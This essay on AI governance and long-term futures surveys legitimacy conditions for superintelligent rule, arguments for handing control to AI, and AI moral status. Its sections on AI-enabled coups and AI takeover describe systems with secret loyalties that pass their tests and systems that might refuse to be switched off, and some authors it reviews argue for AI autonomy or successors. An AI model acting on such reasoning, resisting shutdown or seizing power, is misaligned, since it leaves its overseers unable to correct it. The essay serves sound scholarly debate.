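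Uncertainty about right and wrong makes this problem worse. If we were certain what morality required, we could use it to justify coercion. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) sets out the democratic response to this uncertainty, which is to give everyone affected a say in the rules an AI follows. A good decision may also come from someone who had no right to make it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, holds that we should care about what the powerful decide, how they decide it, and whether they have the authority to do so.

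### Rost's six conditions

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligence could ever have that authority. He deliberately chooses a favourable case, in which the system has a limited job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, and at least tries to do it. National and local governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the system, and its mandate needs regular renewal.

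Rost sets six conditions and treats failure on any one as enough to disqualify the arrangement:

| Condition | What it requires | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | The governed can contest and constrain it | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better design might help |
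| Resilience | Government can carry on if it breaks down | Fails, but better design might help |
| Accountability | It must explain itself and face sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |

The first four failures are structural, meaning they would persist however engineers built the system. Rost traces them to the assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, which political theorists have never needed to state.

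Central bankers usually know more about monetary policy than legislators do. Legislators can still oversee them by checking whether inflation is on target, questioning them with help from staff economists, and appointing someone else. These checks are fairly independent, so a secretive bank may still have to answer to a committee. With a superintelligence, every check would depend on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance. If they lost that ability, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all suffer at once.

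Institutional design might prevent the failures of subsidiarity and resilience. Subsidiarity fails because the system's mandate would tend to grow. Legislatures impressed by its results would give it more to do. In an emergency it might exceed its powers, and people would probably approve afterwards if it succeeded. Many problems also overlap, so the limits of its mandate would be hard to define. An independent body that reviewed and enforced those limits could slow this growth. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system, so Rost suggests using several systems that have different objectives and check one another. Both tasks are difficult, but people who design institutions already understand tasks of this kind.

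To explain the separate failure of legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that is opaque because we lack the tools to inspect it from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. Better tools could solve the first problem. A diligent reader can follow even a difficult 200-page judicial opinion because the judge and the reader think in similar ways. Restricting a superintelligence to reasoning that humans can follow would remove the advantage that made it worth consulting.

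Institutional reform is also the usual remedy for domination. A legislature can narrow an agency's mandate or replace its officials. But if the domination comes from the gap in ability, new officials and new rules don't remove its source. A legal right to override the system is of little use to people who can't exercise it in practice. Because Pettit never had to consider a ruler so much more capable than the people it governs, his theory doesn't explain how they could contest its decisions.

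One objection is that Rost's conditions come from democratic theory, so a superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions vary in how well they meet the conditions. Central banks, for example, largely meet the accountability condition, while a program that American judges used in sentencing partly fails the legitimacy condition. This shows that the conditions can distinguish good human institutions from bad ones, but not that they are the right conditions for a ruler unlike any human. Rost accepts that some failures may instead reveal the limits of the theory.

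The legitimacy problem could also turn out to be one of the fixable failures. Rost acknowledges that it would become a technical problem if a superintelligence could explain its decisions in a form that people could check, and people can often check an answer they could never have found themselves. They would still be dominated, because understanding a ruler's reasons doesn't give anyone the power to refuse.

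### The case for handing over power

*Handoff*, a forum entry last edited in August 2026, defines a handoff as giving AI systems a position of trust, decision-making power, or both. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, gives an everyday example. He used to choose the file structures for his programs, but now he gives Claude, an AI model, a general goal and accepts almost anything it suggests. He also describes a fictional 2028 in which superintelligences obey a human committee but make nearly all the important decisions themselves.

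Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes the assumption that such a handoff would be bad, writing that "it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI." He argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could be much better in all these respects. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

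Davidson adds that a handoff could increase our effective control. If control means setting goals and reliably reaching them, people could gain control by making fewer decisions, just as a delivery company can leave the steering to skilled drivers. He judges a handoff by whether the decisions are good for humans or are what humans would have wanted.

Davidson also expects human wealth and formal political power to reinforce alignment. People would no longer earn wages, but those who owned capital could have AI invest it for them, and governments could tax any income the AI systems earned. Truthful AI advisers could warn leaders who were about to lose control, and everyone could have an AI that represented their political interests. He therefore doubts that gradual disempowerment would affect all of humanity if researchers had solved alignment. He guesses that this is ten times less likely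 than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

He concedes that alignment has to mean much more than AI systems not trying to kill everyone. Even then, he grants, a few officials, executives and owners might keep their power while everyone else lost theirs, leaving most people subordinate to other humans. He also describes a world in which companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users and plays down what humanity is losing.

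Supporters of handoff disagree about how much control to give AI. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for giving AI most high-stakes decisions once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. He wants systems that revise their values through reflection. In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, he called this the most likely route to a great future and said that locking in current human values would be a catastrophe. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes a narrower handoff, in which AI deals with the dangers of powerful AI while people keep control of long-run choices about values, such as how to govern the Earth. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that the systems might later return their powers, so people should keep their own institutions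 in the meantime.

Two theories of authority partly support handing control to a benevolent AI. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. A patient doesn't have to understand a doctor's reasoning, for example, but does need grounds to trust the doctor's record. In the same way, an AI's authority could be legitimate even if no human can follow its reasoning. Fiduciary theory treats a ruler as something like a trustee, whose authority comes from a duty to serve the beneficiaries, even if they didn't choose the trustee.

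Both theories attach conditions, as Rost explains. Raz requires that people be able to judge the authority's record independently. A superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and it could influence the statistics people used to judge it. Fiduciary authority has to be revocable. These theories therefore support handing over decisions when people can measure the results and take the decisions back, but they give much less support to a permanent handoff.

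Davidson and Sparrow could disagree about whether people should live under a benevolent AI even if they agreed on every fact about it. Davidson would judge the AI by its decisions, while Sparrow would judge it by what people could do about a bad one. If the AI never made a bad decision, only those who value freedom from a master for its own sake would have reason to object. But if alignment might fail, people's ability to take power back also matters by Davidson's standard.

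Suppose, for illustration, that a permanent handoff is worth 100 if alignment lasts and 0 if it fails. A revocable handoff is worth 90 either way, because people sometimes interfere unwisely but can recover from a failure. The permanent handoff is then better only if alignment has more than a 90% chance of lasting. This assumes that people would notice a failure and still be able to act, which Rost doubts.

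### The test case

Bales would not consider humanity incapacitated in the world of 2050, because everyone is rich and can usually get a house or medical treatment. Humanity is disenfranchised unless the AI systems also grant requests about the direction of civilisation. Whether humanity is dominated depends on what makes power illegitimate, which Bales mostly leaves open.

Sparrow would say that these people are unfree even if the systems never refuse them anything important. A rehearing gives people some chance to contest the outcome of a lawsuit, but the systems decide the rehearing too. If people voted to hand over power, they resemble a team that chose its coach, except that they cannot dismiss the systems and anyone born after the vote never chose them. Luck would ask whether the systems refuse requests for the right reasons, and the people of 2050 may be unable to find out.

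Authority in this world is less legitimate than in the case Rost examined, because the systems' power has no clear limits and nobody can suspend them. If the systems explained each refusal in terms people could check, their rule would be more legitimate, but people still couldn't reverse it.

Davidson could still call this a good outcome. If the systems refuse only requests that people would regret, the population may get more of what it wants than any electorate does today. But people have lost the formal power that was supposed to protect them, and their wealth depends on property rights enforced by courts that the systems run. Their only remaining protection is the systems' alignment. A parliament that could really recall the systems would answer most of Sparrow's complaint. By Davidson's standard, it would leave the people of 2050 little worse off, apart from the risk that it would use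 that power unwisely.

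## Human dominance over AI, and AI successors

If a parliament could recall the AI systems of 2050, people would be in charge again, and many would call that a victory. This would be human dominance, since people could impose their will on the systems, which would have little recourse. Alternatively, each side could hold powers that the other cannot take away, as a president and a legislature do when each can block the other. Someone can therefore reject rule by AI without hoping for lasting human rule over it.

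Lasting human dominance over AI would be a poor victory if AI systems mattered morally and people used them as slaves, or if only a dozen officials held that power. It might also be a waste if AI systems would make better use of the future than people would.

### AI systems that matter morally

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Humans and many animals have it, and rocks do not. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, start from what they call the standard account, on which moral status depends on the capacity to suffer. An AI system would then have to be conscious to matter. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, so society could be wrong about it in either direction:

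| | AI systems are conscious | AI systems are not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **Society believes they are** | People rightly consider their interests | People make sacrifices for machines that feel nothing |
| **Society believes they are not** | People ignore beings that may suffer | People rightly treat them as tools |

Fernandez and colleagues think the worst mistake would be to treat conscious systems as tools, because their suffering could exceed that of animals in farms and laboratories. They think the second-worst would be to treat systems that feel nothing as conscious, because concern for them could lead us to do less for people and animals. They recommend that developers not try to build conscious AI.

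Under a definition of winning that mentions only human beings, even the worst of these futures could count as a win. People could be rich, free and in full control of AI systems while billions of those systems suffered.

Controlling AI systems might be wrong in itself, even if it causes no suffering. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, points out that the value of control depends on who controls whom. People admire self-control, for instance in a gymnast, and may value it for its own sake, but most think it bad in itself for one adult to control another, with slavery as the extreme case. If AI systems were persons, they would therefore present a dilemma, because losing control of them might be unsafe and keeping it might be wrong.

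Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds, so he worries mainly about what controlling them would symbolize. When Elon Musk presented plans for a humanoid robot in 2021, he said that people would be able to overpower it or run away from it. Nyholm argues that complete control over such a robot, if it looked and behaved like a person, would represent one person's control over another, even if the robot felt nothing. He suggests that companies avoid giving robots a human form unless they have a strong reason to. This advice does not address most of human dominance over AI, because the systems that run an economy need not look human.

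Nyholm also thinks one kind of control over AI could be a virtue. If a hospital pursues its goals through an AI system, the system may count as an extension of the hospital's own agency, and controlling it is then a form of self-control. This account fits scheduling software well but fits a superintelligence badly, because it is hard to regard a system as part of its user if it makes plans nobody else could have made.

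In a 2023 reply, Vacek defended what Chin and colleagues summarise as "limited yet considerable control". Complete control is seldom possible or desirable, since an AI system that could decide nothing for itself would be of little use. But considerable control over other people is often unobjectionable. The head of a research project may require team members to meet deadlines, but not to change their religion. Perhaps control over an advanced robot could be equally harmless if it were limited to the robot's role.

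But researchers can resign, and children grow out of their parents' control. These examples support control that has a purpose and a limit much more strongly than they support permanent control over beings that are as capable as adults and could never leave.

### Servants who want to serve

Engineers might try to avoid the problem by building AI systems that want to serve. Petersen argues in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007) that this would be permissible even if the robots were as intelligent as we are. Bales disagrees in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024), and he tests his view on a case that makes servitude look as good as possible. His AI servants enjoy their work, could leave whenever they liked, and never do anything immoral. Nobody brainwashed them, because they came into existence wanting to serve, and they want nothing else.

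Bales argues that creating such servants would still impair their autonomy, or capacity to govern themselves, partly because all their desires derive from someone else's. They vacuum because a human wants a clean room and cook because a human wants to eat. Bales compares them to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who is utterly devoted to serving her husband, buying the clothes he prefers and inviting the guests he wants to see. She seems to lack self-respect, but unlike the servants, she has some wishes of her own.

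The origin of the servants' desires matters too. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines Ann, an industrious graduate student, and Beth, an easygoing one. The dean hypnotises Beth until her mind works like Ann's. Only Ann seems autonomous, which suggests that autonomy depends partly on how people came to want what they want. Genes and parents shape everyone's desires, but on the account Bales prefers, an influence is illegitimate if it shows a lack of respect for someone's agency. A maker who designs a mind to want only to fulfil the maker's wishes shows this lack of respect by treating it as a tool.

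One defence of creating these servants is that they have nothing to complain about, since they would otherwise never have existed. Bales answers with Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. The couple act wrongly even if the child's life is better than no life at all. Someone who thinks that only suffering and frustrated desires can make a life go badly will still find the comparison unfair, because the child would suffer as a slave and the AI servants would not.

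Bales also limits his conclusion to servants with no desires of their own. He gives a strong reason against creating them, but he allows that other considerations could outweigh it. Breeders have made labradors that love to retrieve, but these dogs also want many things that are of no use to a hunter. An AI system with a broader range of desires might similarly help people without being a mere servant.

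In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that human-grade AI systems should be free to explore values other than those their makers might impose. But a system with that freedom might revise its values in ways that endanger people. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if developers create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid mistreating those systems while also keeping them from threatening humanity. Neither argument is an objection to human dominance over AI systems that have no moral status. Whether human dominance is a moral problem may therefore depend on whether AI systems are conscious, which nobody knows how to establish.

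### Control by a few people

Human dominance over AI could last only if nobody anywhere built a superintelligence that escaped human control. Whoever took on the job of preventing that would need great power over other people as well as machines. "Human control" could then mean that a small group controls AI and uses it to control everyone else.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how such a group might come to power in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Plotters, like rulers, now depend on soldiers and officials, who may refuse to obey. In August 1991, a Soviet coup collapsed within days after an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could end this dependence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify heads of state, military officials and the leaders of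 AI projects as the most likely plotters, and warn that established democracies are also at risk.

It identifies three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- **Loyal workforces.** AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials could be loyal only to the person at the top, so nobody in the chain of command would refuse an order.
- **Secret loyalties.** A system might pass its tests and serve an army faithfully while remaining loyal to someone else, such as an executive at the company that trained it.
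- **Exclusive access.** If only a few people could use the most capable systems, nobody else would have comparable tools with which to resist them.

AI systems could do exactly what their masters wanted throughout such a coup. Carlsmith's definition of solving the alignment problem allows for this. It requires, among other things, that people be in a position to get the main benefits of superintelligence, but it is compatible with a totalitarian regime that uses AI for other ends. Humans would still control AI, but a few people would rule almost everyone else.

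A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that a coup by humans would make a takeover by AI much easier. Plotters who use AI to seize a country have to trust the systems with the means to do it, and they can't easily use other people to keep the systems in check. If the systems had goals of their own, they could keep the power for themselves. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but probably not one who believed a rival was about to attempt a coup.

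One safeguard would be to build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. This would make human control over AI less complete, but the public is safer when a general's machines reject illegal orders than when they obey every command. However, a system that misjudged which orders were illegal could paralyse a legitimate government, and whoever writes the systems' rules might be one of the plotters.

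### Would AI successors do better?

Even a fair and democratic humanity might not be the best custodian of the future. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, considered this possibility in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* An AI that is not trying to do what its operators want might still be happy, kind or wise. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later essay that discusses Christiano's, describes his subject as the possibility that such an AI could be valuable by its own standards and even by ours.

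Christiano calls an AI system a good successor if handing it control of the future would be reasonable. He rejects the intuition, quoted in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, that we should be "happy for our AI descendants, whatever they choose to do". People who feel this way are thinking of AI systems as children. Christiano replies that one could just as well compare them to corporations, and that it is far from obvious that an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit would have any value. He considered the question of which AI systems would be good successors important and neglected.

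Christiano treats successors as a fallback, while Daniel Faggella, an American writer and entrepreneur, thinks creating them should be the purpose of AGI. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value.

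Matthew Barnett, who writes on the ethics and economics of AI, argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that people dismiss AI successors because they picture a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, while real systems might have varied and complicated goals. He also thinks critics overestimate humanity, since few people are strongly motivated to do the most good they can. In his view, AI successors should be compared with what humans would probably do with the future, not with the best they could do.

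Even if a future run by AI successors could be better than one run by humans, it does not follow that anyone should hand over control soon. Suppose, for illustration, that a future run by humans is worth 20, and that a future run by AI successors is worth 30 if they are conscious and 0 if they are not. If there is a 70% chance that they are conscious, handing over control now has an expected value of 0.7 × 30 = 21, slightly more than keeping it forever. But if people first find out whether the systems are conscious, and hand over control only if they are, the expected value is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27. Waiting is the best choice in this example because people can give up control later but may never be able to get it back.

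The calculation optimistically assumes that people could discover the answer and would then give up their power. It also leaves out everyone alive today. The machines would have no right to kill these people, however valuable the machines' future was. It is unclear who would be entitled to choose a successor on everyone's behalf. If the builders of the most advanced systems decided alone that their creation was worthy, a few people would take control of the future from the rest of humanity before AI did.

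### Is an AI takeover always bad?

Barnett put a difficult case to Carlsmith in an online exchange about what "takeover" means. In it, AI systems receive legal rights and become part of society. Over time, they lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth, political power and status. They are sentient, and most of them have strange goals. Humans thrive, and many upload their minds to computers and stop calling themselves human.

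Carlsmith answered that this would be a takeover if most of the power went to AI systems that did not descend from humans. Whether the takeover was bad would depend partly on the future that followed. If the systems' strange goals led to a future of very little value, the takeover would be bad even though they had cooperated and obeyed the law. If the future was highly valuable, the takeover would not be bad, and he would call the systems aligned.

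He admitted that Barnett's case was pushing him towards a different definition, in which only systems that seek power uncooperatively are misaligned in the way that matters. Under that definition, the systems in the example would be acceptable no matter how the future turned out.

The two definitions conflict in some cases. If a group of AI systems legally bought up the world and filled it with something worthless, the takeover would be bad judged by value but not by conduct. The reverse would be true if the group seized power by force and created a paradise. People can judge conduct at the time, whereas the value of a future may take ages to become clear. But people who judged only by conduct would miss the kind of decline that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which every transaction is legal.

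Carlsmith is willing to call some takeovers good, but he regards letting AI systems take over, and hoping to have made them good enough, as an extremely risky last resort. He also points out that people live alongside others who do not share their values. Most people would resist being killed or brainwashed, yet they do not try to conquer the world, partly because they would fail and partly because they have scruples. AI systems might likewise refuse to let anyone switch them off, yet not try to rule.

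### Arrangements in which neither side can overrule the other

If AI systems could protect their own interests without ruling people, neither side would need to dominate the other. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes protecting AI systems from giving them legal autonomy. Laws against child abuse, for example, protect children but leave adults in charge of them. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) argues that autonomy could also make people safer, because a system that can pursue its goals openly and legally has less reason to deceive its makers or escape.

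Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, develop a similar argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). If people and AI systems have conflicting goals, and people can switch the systems off or retrain them, each side has reason to attack first, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. To change these incentives, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Both sides could then gain from continuing trade, which an attack would end.

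Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI systems would gain 40 by attacking humanity, while trading with humanity brings them 5 a year and has a 90% chance of continuing from each year to the next. Trade is then worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 to them in total, so they do better to trade. But if the systems improve until human goods and services are worth only 2 a year to them, the total value of trade falls to 20, and they do better to attack.

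Trade therefore protects people only while they have enough to offer or can deter an attack. A superintelligence might soon need nothing from them. Rights could last longer if many AI systems relied on the same courts, because letting one system rob humans might put the others' property at risk too. But the systems could agree to exclude humans from the law's protection, as human societies have often done to one another.

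AI systems might also get less from the bargain than expected. If anyone can copy an AI worker cheaply, competition will push its wages down towards the cost of running it. A system that had to work constantly to pay for its electricity could legally refuse a job but could rarely afford to. Mutual constraint requires that each side have a real alternative to doing what the other wants, and legal rights alone may not provide one.

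### Tegmark's scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark describes 12 possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017). The table sorts them by who holds power and adds Salib and Goldstein's proposal. How well AI systems fare often depends on whether they are conscious.

| Scenario | Who holds power | How humans fare | How AI systems fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved god | The humans who confine a superintelligence | Very well or very badly, depending on those humans | Perhaps wronged, if they are conscious |
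| 1984 | A human surveillance state | Alive but unfree | No superintelligence exists |
| Reversion | Humans in a society without advanced technology | Alive, with simple lives | None exist |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds | Well, with no need to work | No superintelligence exists |
| Self-destruction | Humans, until they wipe themselves out | Extinct | No superintelligence exists |
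| Gatekeeper | Humans, except that an AI prevents any rival superintelligence | Varies, with limited technology | Uncertain |
| Protector god | A hidden AI that lets people feel in control | Mostly well, with some avoidable suffering | Uncertain |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI that openly runs society | Comfortable, under strict rules | Uncertain |
| Zookeeper | An AI that keeps some humans | Alive and miserable | Uncertain |
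| Conquerors | AI systems | Killed | Perhaps well, or perhaps they feel nothing |
| Descendants | AI systems that gradually replace humans | Content, but they die out | Well, if they are conscious |
| Libertarian utopia | Divided by property rights, which the AI systems could ignore | Some grow rich, but none are secure | Well, if they are conscious |
| Salib and Goldstein's proposal | Divided, as long as each side needs or fears the other | Gain from trade | Gain from trade, with legal rights |

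Who holds power does not by itself determine how good the future is. When AI systems rule, humans may be comfortable, miserable or dead. Outcomes under human rule vary almost as much, since people could use an enslaved god to cure every disease or to run a dictatorship, and they could destroy themselves without AI. A good outcome also does not show who is in charge, since people could have everything they need in both the egalitarian utopia, where they govern themselves, and the benevolent dictatorship, where they do not.

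In both the conquerors and the descendants scenarios, AI systems inherit the world and humans disappear. Most people would see an enormous difference between the two, because the conquerors kill everyone, while the descendants let people live out their lives and die with some pride in what they have made. Someone who counted only the value of the distant future would see little difference if the two sets of AI systems went on to live identical lives.

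Power still matters to how good an outcome is, because those who hold it can usually protect themselves, while those who don't must rely on someone else's good will. Someone who had to choose a row with no further information might reasonably prefer one in which humans had some power. But that preference is a judgement about risk, and new evidence about how well AI systems would govern could change it. Sparrow's objection to domination is different, because no evidence about how kindly the systems would behave could answer it.

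### The test case

The world of 2050 most resembles Tegmark's benevolent dictatorship. Humans have lost the contest for power on any of the accounts of dominance. How much value the future has lost is a separate question that depends partly on whether the AI systems are conscious. If they aren't, all the value in this world lies in the lives of people and animals. If they are conscious and number in the trillions, their welfare could matter more than the houses and medical treatments they provide. Their power doesn't guarantee that they fare well, because the most powerful systems could mistreat countless weaker ones.

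These AI systems are not Bales's willing servants, since they sometimes refuse requests and so must have some aims besides pleasing people. Christiano would ask what they do with the rest of the universe while they look after the Earth. If they do something wonderful with it, they may be good successors even though they have not replaced anyone. For Carlsmith, what they do with it would also help to decide whether this was a bad takeover. Barnett was pushing him towards a definition on which it would matter more whether the systems had seized their position or received it from voters.

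Suppose instead that the American company that built the AI systems could overrule them. Humans would be back in control, but the world's courts and armies would answer to a few executives. An ordinary citizen would have no more recourse than under the AI systems, and might well prefer to be governed by them.

Neither side would rule the other only if people held some power that the systems could not remove, such as a veto over new laws backed by control of the electricity supply. People have no such power in 2050, and a veto that the systems granted on request would not be enough if they could later withdraw it.

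## How good a good future has to be

People and AI systems could share power fairly, with neither able to overrule the other, and still achieve little of what they could. If they lived in comfort on one planet for a million years, that would be an enormous improvement on the present, but it might be a near-total failure compared with the best future open to them.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays, some co-written with Fin Moorhouse, measures outcomes against the best possible future. It argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, because a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still achieve only a small fraction of what was possible.

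### Survival times flourishing

The series is based on a simple model, called the SF model in *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025). It approximates the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S*, or surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *F*, or flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we avoid such a loss, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve.

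MacAskill illustrates the model with an 80% chance that we survive and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one if we do, figures he describes as close to his own views. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the value of the best feasible future.

| | Survival | Flourishing | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| Perfect survival | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
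| Perfect flourishing | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |

If the chance of survival is 80% and flourishing is at 10%, perfect flourishing would add 36 times as much value as perfect survival. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk of catastrophe, since 0.8 × 0.125 and 1 × 0.1 both equal 0.1.

The ratio depends heavily on the starting figures. At 99% survival and 1% flourishing, it is almost 10,000 to one in favor of flourishing. But someone who fears AI much more than MacAskill does might put survival at 20% and flourishing at 60%. Perfect survival would then add 48 points and perfect flourishing only 8, so preventing catastrophe would matter six times as much.

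MacAskill also suspects that the model overstates the benefit of survival. A world that barely escapes catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, so it may do worse than average afterward. If such worlds achieved only 5% of what was possible, perfect survival would add one point instead of two.

These figures measure how much value is at stake but not how much of it anyone could secure. Nobody knows how to bring about perfect flourishing, or even whether deliberate efforts would raise the level of flourishing by one point. MacAskill regards this as the best argument against his position, and he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

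### What the percentages mean

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) sets zero at human extinction, as Greaves does, provided that no morally valuable successor replaces us. It sets 100% at the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future worth at least 90% is near-best, or a "eutopia", and one worth at least 50% is mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define the values between extinction, at 0%, and the best feasible future, at 100%. A future is worth 50% if having it for certain is exactly as good as tossing a coin between those two outcomes. This makes their thesis more demanding than it first sounds, because if a comfortable future is worth less than 50%, the coin toss is better, even though it has an even chance of ending humanity. They admit that this is not intuitive. They add that a gamble could be the better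 thing to hope for and still be wrong to take, because it may be wrong to run such risks on behalf of other people.

In the model, crossing 50% or 90% adds no extra value. Going from 45% to 55% is worth exactly as much as going from 10% to 20%. The model therefore has no natural line between a good future and a disappointing one. Anyone who wants a line has to draw it on other grounds, such as what people are entitled to or what they could reasonably have hoped for.

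### Many ways to go wrong

Moorhouse and MacAskill test their thesis on a future they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances safely, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most readers would probably call this future mostly great without hesitation.

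The main reason for doubt is that people often fail to recognize serious moral failures in their own society. Most societies since the invention of farming have accepted slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and even the victims did not always see these as wrong. People today may be missing similar failures. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, which might cancel out most of the gains in human welfare. People with other values see different catastrophes, such as abortion, the decline of religion or extreme inequality.

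Common-sense utopia could have hidden flaws. It might be far too small if a galaxy full of good lives is better than a solar system full of them. Its citizens might own digital minds that enjoy their work but have a right to be free. If citizens gave those minds the vote instead, the minds could soon outnumber humans and abandon whatever is distinctively valuable about human life. Citizens might also misunderstand what makes a life go well. If only pleasant experience matters, lives full of learning and friendship could waste vast resources that might have supported machines in constant bliss, but filling the universe with such machines would be a waste if learning and friendship matter for their own sake.

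If a future's value is the product of several factors instead of their sum, one flaw can ruin it. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors has an average score of 0.78, but the product is 0.02. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such a future to a person whose life is going well in every respect except for severe depression. The person is one problem away from an excellent life but may be no better off than most people.

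They then imagine that a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. The average future scores (½)⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034, while the best in a thousand scores about 0.48. Their stricter definition of the best feasible future is the best in ten thousand, which scores about 0.64. Only about 0.6% of futures reach half that score.

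This result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about population and the use of space. If the five factors always had the same score, the average future would be worth about 0.17, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. The result also depends on multiplying the factors. If they were added instead, failing completely on one of the five would remove at most a fifth of the value. The model illustrates how a single flaw could ruin a future, but it doesn't provide evidence that this will happen.

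### If value rises in proportion to resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a second argument for the model, based on how the value of a future depends on the resources people use. On the simplest view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. They estimate that humanity could reach 20 billion galaxies. On this view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

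Spreading through all those galaxies would not be enough. Suppose a civilisation settled 60% of them but got only 30% as much value from each as the best use would. It would achieve 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think 30% may be optimistic, because the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all the others. They cite a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is slight evidence, since intensity is not the same as value and human memories are a poor guide to what other minds might experience.

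Proportional value also implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will find this unacceptable, which is a good reason to consider whether value levels off.

### If value levels off

Suppose the first star system that people use well matters a great deal, and each further one matters less. For illustration, the value of using *r* star systems well could be *r* ÷ (*r* + 1). About 10²² stars are within reach.

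| Star systems used well | Proportional value | Value that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing | 50% |
| 9 | Almost nothing | 90% |
| Half of all within reach | 50% | Almost 100% |
| All within reach | 100% | Almost 100% |

If value levels off like this, there is something close to a threshold after all. A future with nine good star systems is near-best, and the remaining ten thousand billion billion add very little value. Common-sense utopia in a single solar system is already mostly great.

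Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that few versions of this view are so easy to satisfy. It may be the value of the whole universe, including any aliens, that levels off. Human civilisation would then add so little to the total that each new galaxy would count for about as much as the one before. Similarly, a millionaire gets less from an extra dollar than a poor person does, but about as much from the second extra dollar as from the first. In practice, value would again be proportional to resources.

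The target is large only if the levelling off applies to humanity's own contribution, and even then its size depends on how we count bad things. Suppose people settle every star within reach but use nine star systems for something terrible. If we apply the formula to the good and the bad separately, the good is worth almost 100% and the bad −90%, which leaves about 10%. A flaw affecting a tiny fraction of the civilisation's resources would therefore wipe out most of the value.

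We could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula. Nine bad star systems would then make no noticeable difference, and a wide range of futures would be near-best. But suppose a future contained a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of happiness that exactly offset them, and one common-sense utopia around one star. It would be worth 50%, but without the utopia it would be worth no more than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible that one star system could make such a difference, and they conclude that most reasonable views make near-best futures hard to reach.

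They are right that this version gives a strange result, but so does proportional value, which favours the 0.001% gamble. If every theory gives a strange result in some case, one such case is a weak reason to reject the theory that best fits common sense about ordinary good futures. Their classification also covers only theories that can rank every possible future, which they acknowledge is a substantial assumption.

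### Contentment and population

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that although most people would be content with far less than the best, contentment is a poor guide to how much better things could be. People often think that one more achievement would make their lives nearly ideal, then find they want something else. Future people might redesign their desires so that mediocre lives satisfied them completely. People in a small civilisation also wouldn't miss those who could have existed in a larger one.

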